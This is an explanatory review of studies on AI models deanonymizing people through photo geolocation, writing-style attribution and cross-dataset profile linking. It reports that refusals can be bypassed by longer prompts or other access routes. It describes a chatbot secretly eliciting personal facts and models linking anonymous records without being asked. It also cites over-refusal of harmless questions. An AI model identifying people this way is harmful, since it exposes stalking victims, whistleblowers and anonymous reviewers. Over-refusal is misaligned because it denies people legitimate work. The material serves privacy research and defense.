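A photograph can reveal where it was taken even if it doesn't reveal anyone's name. For *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 500 photographs with iPhones in and around six Californian cities, including staged selfies and pictures of private homes. They gave each photograph to 13 models with the question "Where is it?" and required an address as the answer. For comparison, they gave the task to 268 crowd workers with less than six months' experience of working out locations from pictures.

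The researchers measured how far each answer was from the true location. They also counted how many photographs each model placed within 564 meters, because California's privacy law treats a location that precise as sensitive personal information. The table shows some of the results when each model gave a single guess.

| Who answered | Photographs answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
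| Crowd workers | 99% | 37 km | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17% |
| OpenAI o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 31 km | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 30 km | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6% |

The median errors cover only the photographs a model answered. GPT-4o looks very precise because it answered so few, probably the easiest. The last column is better for comparing models because it counts every photograph. Crowd workers are also a weak benchmark for a stalker, who may spend days on a photograph that a paid worker studies for a few minutes.

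A circle with a radius of 564 meters covers one square kilometer, which in a city can contain thousands of homes, and the models rarely found the exact home. They also did worse on the most sensitive pictures. The share they placed within 564 meters was about 11 percentage points lower for pictures of homes than for pictures of a person in a public place, and another 3 points lower for pictures of a person at home. The hardest pictures showed clues only as reflections, for example in a car body or a window. The researchers included these because of a 2019 case in which a stalker located a Japanese singer from reflections in her eyes.

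Some attackers need much less precision. Someone looking for a former partner who has moved away may not know which part of the country to search, and a location estimate that is off by 4 kilometers still reveals the town. After that, the former partner's workplace or children's school may be enough to find her.

The models worked mainly from ordinary features of the scene. Luo and colleagues sorted the clues that three of the models had used, and the most common included architecture, vegetation, light, license plates, street signs and garbage bins. None of this requires recognizing a face, so a model that strictly refuses to name people can still work out where a photo was taken. Suppose a woman posts selfies from her balcony under a made-up name. The model may decline to say who she is but narrow down the neighborhood from the roofs and a bus stop. The attacker can then look for the balcony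 in street-level images online and read her name on the doorbell, though they may not need her name once they have the location.

The attacker will often have more than one picture. If each had a hypothetical 10% chance of leading to the right square kilometer, ten pictures would give a 65% chance that at least one did. The real chance would be lower because pictures of the same home tend to show the same clues. But if several guesses land in one neighborhood, the attacker also learns which guess to trust. The experiment asked about one picture at a time, so it probably understates what someone could do with all the pictures in an account.

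A model that gives no answer may still be able to work out the location. The researchers took the photographs for which GPT-4o had given no usable address and told it to reason about the visual clues before answering. It then gave an address for 74% of them, and placed 12% of them within 564 meters of the true location. Combined with its original results, this would put GPT-4o within that distance for roughly 16% of all the photographs, close to GPT-5. The new prompt required no special access or technical skill.

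Luo and colleagues also tried five defenses, and none gave reliable protection without making the model less useful. Llama Guard 4, Meta's filter for harmful prompts and images, consistently labeled the requests as safe. Blurring the most revealing objects left other clues for the models to use. Adding carefully designed noise to a picture suppressed answers but also made the models worse at reading text and answering questions about the picture. Random noise helped only when it was strong enough to spoil the image. Models instructed to protect people's locations refused many harmless questions and still answered some of the risky ones.

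## Experiments on writing style: naming the author of a text

People who write anonymously can leave out their employer and home town, but it is much harder to hide how they write. *Stylometry* means measuring writing habits to work out who wrote a text. It mostly uses habits that writers rarely notice, such as how often they use function words ("the", "but", "upon"), how they build sentences, and where they put commas and dashes. Function words are especially useful because they appear in every text, whatever its subject. In the 1960s the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used them to study twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, American political essays from the 1780s, that could have been written by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. Hamilton used "upon" much more often than Madison, and the word hardly appears in the disputed essays, which is evidence that Madison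 wrote them.

Burrows' Delta, a standard method, compares how often texts use each of the most common words. Suppose writers use "but" five times per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of one. An anonymous text that uses it seven times per thousand is two standard deviations above average. If one suspect is usually 1.5 standard deviations above average and another is 1 below, their differences from the text are 0.5 and 3, so the first suspect fits better on this word. The researcher averages these differences over a hundred or more words and picks the suspect with the smallest average.

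Older methods like this need a list of suspects and writing samples from each, and they become much less accurate as the list grows. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) still gave language models a list, asking them to choose among five possible authors of a scientific paper. In early trials without a list, the models had often given incomplete answers or named people outside the dataset. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined stylometric measurements with a language model's reasoning, and the system worked especially well when it also had a database.

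### A journalist's unpublished drafts

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had named her as the writer of an unpublished column about a foreign television series after she gave it the first 125 words. It did so without a list of candidates or other samples of her writing. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Google's Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

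Claude also named Piper as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT got the review and the essay right, and every Gemini guess that Piper reported was wrong. To check that Claude wasn't using account information, Piper switched off its memory, had a friend repeat the tests on another computer, and tried the API, the direct connection that software developers use. Account information did affect the results of one reader who tried to repeat the test. Claude first gave other writers' names, most of them from a list of favorite writers in the reader's saved preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

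Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. When given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's writing habits. If so, even a wrong name could lead an attacker to the target's social circle.

Another reader suggested that Claude may instead have learned from its training data that Piper tests new models by asking them to guess authors, which few people do. Piper would then be a sensible guess when someone asks Claude who wrote a text that sounds roughly like Piper. This would explain why Claude recognized an essay Piper wrote in high school, and why it wrongly named Piper as the author of a friend's message. One could test this by giving Claude many texts by similar writers and counting how often it wrongly answers "Kelsey Piper".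 Piper ran too few tests on friends' writing to measure this.

Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude named from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel and from a eulogy with some personal details removed. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers repeated Piper's result with part of a 2019 book, though Claude may have seen that text in training. These cases make it less likely that Claude was just guessing, but people whom Claude failed to recognize had less reason to write about it.

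### Eighteen thousand texts

A much larger test followed in November 2026. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models 18,677 texts, one at a time, and asked who wrote each. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples. Each answer included a name, reasons and a level of confidence.

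The researchers chose texts whose authorship the models could not have memorized. Most were peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which never made its 3,342 reviewers public. Hal Daumé, one of the researchers, had been a program chair and ran this part alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Six people also contributed their own private reviews. The remaining texts appeared online after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, so that model cannot have trained on them. Anthropic released the newer Claude Fable 5.2 after the researchers had finished collecting texts, but its training data ends in June 2026, before these texts appeared.

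The researchers removed bylines, affiliations, email addresses, bibliographies and acknowledgments, and excluded Reddit comments that contained the writer's username. They kept passages where authors cited their own work. The table shows how often four of the models named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% |
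| Private reviews by six people | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| New papers on language technology | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% |

The fifth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was the only one with open weights, and it never scored above 8%. An attacker who wanted this ability in November therefore had to use a company's servers, where the company could refuse. That may not last, since Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older.

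For papers, a model could name one junior and one senior researcher, and its answer counted as correct if either was an author. The low figures for journal reviews are partly due to AI-written text. A detector labeled about half of those reviews as AI-written, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of these, compared with 45% of those labeled human. It did best on reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, naming 78% of the reviewers. That figure apparently excludes AI-written reviews and is based on at most 90 reviews, many by prominent experts.

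The guessing-game explanation cannot account for about 8,400 correct names among ICML reviewers, though it may still partly explain Piper's case. The ICML test was easier than naming the author of an arbitrary blog post, because a review of a machine learning paper narrows the candidates to several thousand researchers, but random guesses among them would almost never be right.

### Writers the models know

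Accuracy depended heavily on how familiar a model was with the writer. Outsiders can't inspect these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3, without showing it any text. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified about 60% of texts by writers they rated 3, and 1% to 4% of texts by writers they rated 0. For ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 76% of the time about reviewers it rated 3 and never about those it rated 0.

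On Reddit, these ratings predicted success better than how much a person posted. Given one account that Opus 5.5 identified and one that it didn't, the identified account has the higher rating about 89% of the time, while posting activity distinguishes the two correctly 78% of the time. People can get a rough idea of their own exposure by asking a model to rate how familiar their name is. But a low rating doesn't guarantee safety, since 70 of Argon's 126 correct answers on Reddit were for accounts with an average rating below 1.5.

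More direct measures of public writing show the same pattern:

- Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of the 165 comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community in a year. For people with 1 to 50 posts the figure was 13%, and for people with none it was 2%.
- It named the author of all 34 stories by writers whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of the stories by writers without a profile there.

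Accuracy also varied by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming forums because that improves a model's coding.

These results mainly concern people who have published a lot under one name or username. So far, a whistleblower with a list of published papers is at much greater risk from this method than someone who has posted little, which probably describes many people hiding from a stalker. Fable 5.2 also did better on longer texts, naming the author of 43% of stories over 4,000 words and 14% of those under 500. The Reddit comments all had at least 200 words, so the test doesn't show whether a model could name the author of a two-line message.

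The Reddit figure can also mislead, because each comment had already appeared under the username that the model had to name. The danger is greater when someone posts from a throwaway account and a model names their main one. Desai and colleagues did not test pairs of throwaway and main accounts, and people may write differently from a throwaway. Linking a username to a real name also usually takes other clues from the person's profile. The ICML result is closer to a real attack because the reviewers wrote anonymously, the correct answers were real names, and an author whose paper they had rejected might want to retaliate.

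A model that knows how someone writes may also be able to imitate them, which could help a fraudster pose as a victim's friend. The researchers asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, then asked it who had written them. For users it knew well and had already identified from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated 45% of the time. It never did so for users it neither knew nor had identified. People who know the imitated user might be harder to fool than the model.

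### Knowing which names to believe

The model's stated confidence helps an attacker a great deal in deciding whether to trust a name it gives. On the roughly 3,100 texts that were not private, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. It stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker who ignored the other answers would still correctly identify the author of about 22% of the texts, or four fifths of those the model got right.

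Other models' confidence is less useful. At the same cutoff, Opus 5.5 was correct 76% of the time and Argon 53%. DeepSeek stated an average confidence of 43% but was correct about 5% of the time.

Fable 5.2's precision would probably be lower on writing by the general public. In the test, it gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 3.4% of the texts. If it made this mistake equally often on ordinary people's posts and confidently recognized only one writer in a hundred, 23% of its confident names would be right.

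Repeating the question is another way to filter out wrong answers, because Fable 5.2's wrong guesses tended to change from one attempt to the next. It gave the same username in all five attempts for 404 Reddit comments, and 310 of those usernames (77%) were correct. These checks are affordable even in bulk. In a related test of whether a human or an AI had written a text, Fable 5.2 cost about 20 cents per text, while the web-searching agent of Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4 per profile.

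Letting a model reason for longer helps most with people it barely knows. For 19 Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 44% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was around 90% at every setting. It identified none of the unfamiliar accounts below the highest setting, and 8% at the highest. Nineteen accounts are too few for a precise estimate, but the main test ran Fable 5.2 one or more steps below its highest reasoning setting, so the results in the table probably understate what it can do.

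### Style or subject matter

A model may name an author correctly by using the content of a text instead of, or as well as, its style. One journal reviewer wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher", which rules out nearly everyone else, and Fable 5.2's explanation for naming the reviewer included that remark. For a new story by the novelist Joyce Carol Oates, its explanation included both the clipped sentences and the subject matter.

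These explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Piper found many of them absurd. ChatGPT's explanation for the college essay, for example, was that it was clearly by someone who would go on to explain complex policy ideas. Desai and colleagues used Argon with Google Search to check factual claims in four models' explanations, and found support for 96% of the claims Argon could assess. But a claim about a person can be true even if the model didn't use it to identify them.

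Changing the model's input is a better test. Of the public journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the rest, so self-citation is a strong clue, though few reviews contain it.

A paper's topic can reveal a lot about who wrote it. The researchers took 34 recent papers that their detector had labeled human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who work on the subject. It named an author for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. The figure was 76% when it read the full text and was asked who wrote it. More than half of its success on these papers might therefore come from knowing who works on which topics.

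Topic helps much less with reviews. Opus 5.5 guessed the reviewer correctly 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time from the review itself. However, a review contains the reviewer's opinions, technical interests and favorite references as well as their style. The researchers did not run these checks on the ICML reviews because their ethics approval didn't cover them, so it is unclear how much of the 55% comes from style.

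### Disguising a text

The researchers also asked Argon to rewrite texts so that the author's style was harder to recognize but the meaning stayed the same. They then asked Opus 5.5 and Argon to name the authors again. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41% | 16% |
| Reddit comments | 17% | 10% |
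| Public journal reviews | 21% | 15% |
| Stories | 20% | 16% |
| Papers | 35% | 31% |

Style seems to matter a lot in the private reviews, where rewriting prevented about 60% of the correct answers, but little in papers, where it prevented about 10%. Rewriting separates style from content only roughly, because it can remove details that point to the author and keep some of the style. Models may also do worse on a rewrite because it reads like AI text.

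Rewriting a text only partly protects its author, and it helps the best-known writers least. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the author of 32 before rewriting and of 27 or 28 afterwards. The researchers did not test rewritten texts on Fable 5.2, which would probably name more of the authors. More careful rewriting might hide authors better. Zhang and Zhang used their system's reasoning about who wrote a news article to decide what to change, and they report that this made authors harder to identify while keeping the meaning.

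The results for journal reviews suggest that people could hide their identity better by letting an AI write the whole text, though reviewers who do that may also be less well known and so harder to name anyway. Letting an AI write everything also means giving up one's own voice, which is a big loss for a blogger. Deleting old posts may keep them out of future training data, but it doesn't change models already trained on them.

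Developers could try to keep a model from linking names to writing styles, for example by removing usernames from forum posts in its training data, much as they can remove names from photo captions. For Reddit, this might have little effect on what else the model learns, because it rarely needs to know who wrote a comment to learn from it. Removing names would be harder for scientists and novelists, whose names are tied to their work all over the web. Desai and colleagues did not test this approach.

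### Refusals that depend on how one asks

The models rarely refused to name authors in the main test, where the researchers used them through the API. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, on fewer than 2% of the texts. But in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API.

To find out why, they gave Fable 5.2 a sample of 500 Reddit comments and 500 journal reviews through both routes. They also compared their usual detailed prompt with a short one that asked who wrote the text. In Claude Code, they switched off all tools and replaced the standing instructions with their own. Well-known writers made up a larger share of the samples than of the full collections.

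| Prompt and route | Reddit: names given | Reddit: correct | Reviews: names given | Reviews: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, API | 480 | 181 | 442 | 134 |
| Short, API | 296 | 157 | 294 | 128 |
| Detailed, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 184 | 97 |
| Short, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 64 | 47 |

With the short prompt in Claude Code, Fable 5.2 correctly named only 22 Reddit users, 88% fewer than with the detailed prompt through the API. Refusal can therefore block most of the identifications that the model is able to make, but it offers little protection if an attacker can get around it by using another route or a longer prompt. In April, Piper similarly used a more forceful prompt to overcome Claude's reluctance to identify a student applying to college.

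Using the short prompt through the API mostly reduced the model's wrong answers. On Reddit, it gave 184 fewer names than with the detailed prompt, but only 24 fewer correct ones. In place of many of the missing names, the model output a statement that it could not tell who the writer was, which helps an attacker by removing bad leads.

When Fable 5.2 refused, it seldom mentioned privacy. With the short prompt in Claude Code, it refused to name the writers of 443 Reddit comments. It mentioned the harm of naming the wrong person in 422 of these refusals and privacy in only six. If the stated reason is the real one, refusals may become rarer as models get better at naming the right person.

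## Experiments on scattered data: linking profiles to people

People who write under a made-up name often mention their commute, degree or employer, and these details can identify them even if no model can recognize their writing style. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested attribute inference, the first step in identifying someone this way. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight facts about each writer, including age, sex, income and location. In one of their invented examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

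GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. A guess counted as right if it agreed with the researchers, who had read the profiles and could also see which forum each comment came from. They scored only the facts they felt fairly sure of, 1,066 out of a possible 4,160, or about two per profile. The result therefore means that GPT-4 noticed nearly everything a careful reader would, at about a hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time, but not that it could work out most things about most people.

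An attacker who can talk to the target can draw out personal details instead of waiting for revealing posts. Staab and colleagues also set up a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. It guessed 59% of these facts correctly, though the users were simulated by AI models.

Two facts are seldom enough to identify someone. Staab and colleagues noted that an attacker could look up inferred facts in public records, but they did not try it. An agent with web access can search those records itself and then check each candidate against the rest of the profile.

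### From a profile to a name

Lermen and colleagues used a web-searching agent that named 226 of 338 Hacker News users at a cost of $1 to $4 each. A model first made the same kind of inference, summarizing each user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. The researchers then removed details that led straight to the person, such as personal websites, social media handles and the names of software projects the person had founded. They kept employers, universities, local cafes, hobbies and even the names of colleagues. The agent then searched for someone who fitted the remaining description.

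It did worse in two smaller tests on Reddit. Of 25 academics whose usernames contained their real names (which the researchers hid), it named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their résumés, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. Many people in the second group had discussed software only in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects, so there was little to search for.

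Each of these tests gives only one pair of precision and recall figures, and the results depend on commercial search engines whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that matches people between two fixed collections without using the web.

### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The largest collection contained about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles that users had linked to from their Hacker News accounts, removed the links, and had the system find the account for each profile. This is the stalker's version of the problem, from name to account. The system works in four stages:

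1. **Extract.** A model turns each person's posts or LinkedIn page into a short biography.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each biography into a vector, so that similar biographies have similar vectors. The system shortlists the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest account on the shortlist, or none. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then examines that one pair in detail.
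4. **Calibrate.** GPT-5.2 states its confidence, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen level.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| All four stages, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method found one person out of 987. It adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix method to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as programming languages and employers. They designed the original for film ratings, so the comparison probably overstates the new system's advantage.

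Lermen and colleagues ran a fairer test on film discussions. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users between the main film forum and five smaller ones, and limited both methods to film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the new system matched 2.8% of users and the classical method matched none. At 90% precision, the new system matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

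The reasoning stage accounts for most of the gain at high precision. Vector similarity is good for making a shortlist, but it is a poor way to judge which matches an attacker can trust.

A few errors can change the 45.1% figure a lot, because it corresponds to 445 correct matches and 99% precision then allows only four wrong ones. In the researchers' analysis of gallery size, recall at 99% precision for the same 89,000 accounts is 33.0%.

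Someone with many targets can rank the proposed matches and keep only the most plausible. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and looked for the later parts among 10,000 candidates. A small model compared the proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible, and 15 rounds of these comparisons produced a ranking. By keeping only the top of the ranking, they matched a third of the users at 99% precision. This method suits a government with thousands of targets, but not a stalker with one target, because a single match can't be ranked against others.

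### Larger galleries

Recall falls slowly as the gallery grows. In the Hacker News test, at 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 accounts, 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. On average, each tenfold increase in gallery size lowered recall by about 9 percentage points. Lermen and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. A similar extrapolation from the Reddit histories gave about 35% for a million.

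The 100-million figure is for a gallery more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. Among the smaller galleries, recall fell by between 5 and 14 percentage points when gallery size increased tenfold. If the loss per tenfold increase stayed at 5 points beyond 89,000 accounts, recall at 100 million would be roughly 40%. If the loss were 14 points, recall would be roughly 13%. The decline could also become steeper, because the reasoning stage can't recover an account that has dropped off the shortlist. These forecasts also assume that everyone the attacker looks for is in the gallery, which keeps precision high.

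### Test subjects who weren't hiding

A reader of Lermen and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the test users were not trying to stay anonymous. The researchers agree that this may inflate recall, but reply that the rate of wrong names should still hold for other people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about an average profile than about a test profile. On this view, when the system gives a name, it is likely to be right whoever the target is.

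This reply is only partly convincing. In their own tests, the web-searching agent gave a wrong name for 7% of the Hacker News users, 20% of the Reddit academics and 3% of the people seeking career advice. The last two groups are small, so some of the difference may be chance, but the rate doesn't look constant. Even if it were, precision would fall when the agent identified fewer people correctly. If it gave a wrong name for 7% of a more careful group and the right name for only 10%, 59% of its names would be right.

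A commenter on Schneier on Security's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2026) suggested that people who have worked hard to stay anonymous are probably still safe, and that the technique mainly affects people whom nobody would previously have paid an investigator to find. That seems about right for a dissident who has been careful from the start, but it is less reassuring for someone who began hiding from a former partner last month and has ten years of ordinary posts online.

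### Interviews without an answer key

Experiments on genuinely anonymous people avoid this bias, but nobody can be sure which identifications are correct. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. The 125 scientists among them described a recent project from the first idea to the final result. Such a description can be nearly as distinctive as the abstract of the resulting paper.

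In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 scientists who seemed to be discussing published work, then used an agent to search for it. Seven of the agent's matches had very high confidence, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Each search cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, but matching a transcript to a paper with five authors only narrows the scientist's identity to five people.

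Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists. It named 11, but two of the transcripts contradicted the career of the person named, so the team accepted nine. Ko and colleagues used a third agent and also confirmed six scientists, but they couldn't tell whether these were the same six Li had found, because neither team disclosed names.

Being named could hurt the participants, some of whom had criticized colleagues, admitted to weak technical skills, or described uses of AI that their institution or a journal might forbid. Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down. The company replied that participants had agreed to publication and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

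A person who checks a match by hand can catch contradictions, but may still accept a wrong name that happens to fit. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used repetition as a further check on all 1,250 interviews. Their agent initially gave a confident name for 72 of them, 11 of which needed a second run because the agent had first found only the dataset itself. They kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs. Only 42 names passed, so about four in ten of the confident names were unreliable. A separate method identified one more person, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4% of participants. Some of these identifications could still be wrong, since an agent can make the same mistake every time.

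The count also depends on what qualifies as identification. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, found 53 identifiable transcripts in the same dataset, but that figure includes cases where the agent narrowed the interviewee down to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

### What the models already knew

Wen and Li had a model write 822 interviews so that they would know who each interviewee was. Each interview was about a real person who had answered questions under their own name on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. The interviews included facts from those pages but not the person's name. Nine models, in 15 configurations, tried to identify the interviewees, most with up to ten web searches. The best five configurations succeeded on 47% to 48% of the interviews. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right. Two of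 the five configurations used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

The gap between 48% here and 3.4% among Anthropic's real participants suggests that the choice of people matters a lot, although the lower figure also comes from a small model and a stricter check. More than half of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers, company founders, professors or actors, and all of them had chosen to be public. Counting only names given with high confidence, the configurations found professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%, so fame was not what made someone easy to find. A professor's employer, field and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each film with a large cast.

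A model may also recognize someone from memory and use the web only to confirm the identification. Lermen and colleagues suspected that their models' training data included Hacker News and Reddit, but argued that memory alone couldn't explain why more reasoning improved the results. When Wen and Li tested for recall from memory by switching off web access, three open-weight models still identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees.

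Kimi K3's search records show both routes. For 22% of the interviews, it searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it, so the name came from the model itself. For another 19%, it searched for the name only after a result had mentioned it. Without the web, it still identified the person in 81% of the first group but only 25% of the second. Disconnecting search would therefore prevent only about half of this model's identifications.

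Agents that did search struggled mainly to find the right page. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the agents answered correctly 91% of the time, but even the best configuration retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. Companies that supply search to AI agents may therefore be able to prevent some identifications that the model's developer can't.

An attacker could also use the models' confidence to judge which answers to trust. For six configurations, keeping only the names given with high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

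### Hiding the clues

Removing names and places from a text gives limited protection. When Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their dataset through a commercial anonymization tool that deleted every location it detected, GPT-4's accuracy at guessing where the commenters lived fell only from 86% to 55%. GPT-4 could still use regional slang and other context.

Li and colleagues tried a more thorough method on their 53 identifiable interviews. An agent worked out which details could identify the person, and a model then rewrote only those passages. After a standard tool masked names and similar identifiers, three attacking agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53 people. After the rewriting, they identified between zero and seven, and the interviews kept about three quarters of the information a researcher would want.

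Adding false details also makes people harder to identify, but it makes the text less accurate. Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in 143 of their invented interviews with plausible false ones, which lowered the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

These methods suit an organization that is about to publish a dataset, but they do little for someone whose old posts are already in other people's copies of Reddit's data.

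### Identifying people during ordinary work

Ko and colleagues studied whether agents identify people without special algorithms, and even without being asked. They first repeated the Netflix attack, using general instructions and a set of 1,000 subscribers instead of 480,189. Given two ratings with errors added, GPT-5 picked the right subscriber 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the classical method. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right 53% of the time, and its results varied widely from sample to sample. With eight ratings, every method was right at least 97% of the time.

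The researchers then used the search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. They excluded histories in which people seemed to have searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. A web-searching agent identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public records. Identifying the person behind a history also links them to any searches in it about illness, debt or divorce. Because the researchers had picked promising histories, the result can't be used to estimate how many AOL users an agent could find.

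A third test used 30 ChatGPT conversations from the researchers' own group. The agent named one person, and the researchers could confirm the answer because they knew who was in the group. For most of the other conversations, the agent only narrowed the possibilities to a broad set of people.

To study requests that don't mention identification, Ko and colleagues built a benchmark called InferLink. Each test has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person is in both. The tables share five kinds of facts, such as product categories and the number of refunds. The user asks for one of three things:

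- an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more
- a search for anyone who appears in both tables
- a search for a particular customer in the anonymous table

Without being asked, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person's two records in 77% of the ordinary analyses, compared with 40% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 13% for GPT-5. With facts about personal traits and habits, Claude 4.5 did so in 16 of 20 tests. When the user asked for anyone in both tables, the three models' rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5, 48% for o4-mini and 85% for GPT-5.

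The researchers had designed the ordinary tasks to require more than one table, so matching rows was a natural first step that a human analyst might also take. The tables were also tiny, with only 100 possible pairs. The result is still a problem for a hospital or shop that lets an agent work on supposedly anonymous records, because a report on spending habits could name a reviewer.

### Refusals and instructions not to identify

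Models rarely refused these tasks. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 refused none of their requests to infer personal attributes, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8% and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%. Many of PaLM 2's refusals involved comments on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safeguard.

In InferLink, no model refused an ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 refused 4 of the 60 requests to find anyone in both tables and none of the 60 requests to find a particular customer. GPT-5 had the highest refusal rate, 5 of 20, when the user named a customer and the clues were places and times. It succeeded 13 times in that version, down from 18 when the user named nobody, so refusals seem to explain the whole drop. Ko and colleagues suggest that a named target combined with places and times resembled surveillance, which GPT-5's safety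 training may have covered.

They also tested standing instructions that told the agent not to link anonymous records to people, to refuse requests to find a specific person, and to offer overall statistics instead. The table compares results with and without these instructions.

| Request and model | Person linked | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis, o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 82% → 75% |
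| Ordinary analysis, GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 87% → 77% |
| Ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 97% → 92% |
| Particular customer, o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 77% → 60% |
| Particular customer, GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 87% → 82% |
| Particular customer, Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 99% → 45% |

Ko and colleagues see the last row as a sign that Claude 4.5 refused too much. But the instructions forbid finding a particular customer in anonymous records, so some of that loss is intended. The ordinary analyses are a better measure of the effect on legitimate work, and there the instructions lowered task completion by 5 to 10 percentage points. That seems a fairly small loss for preventing most of the linking.

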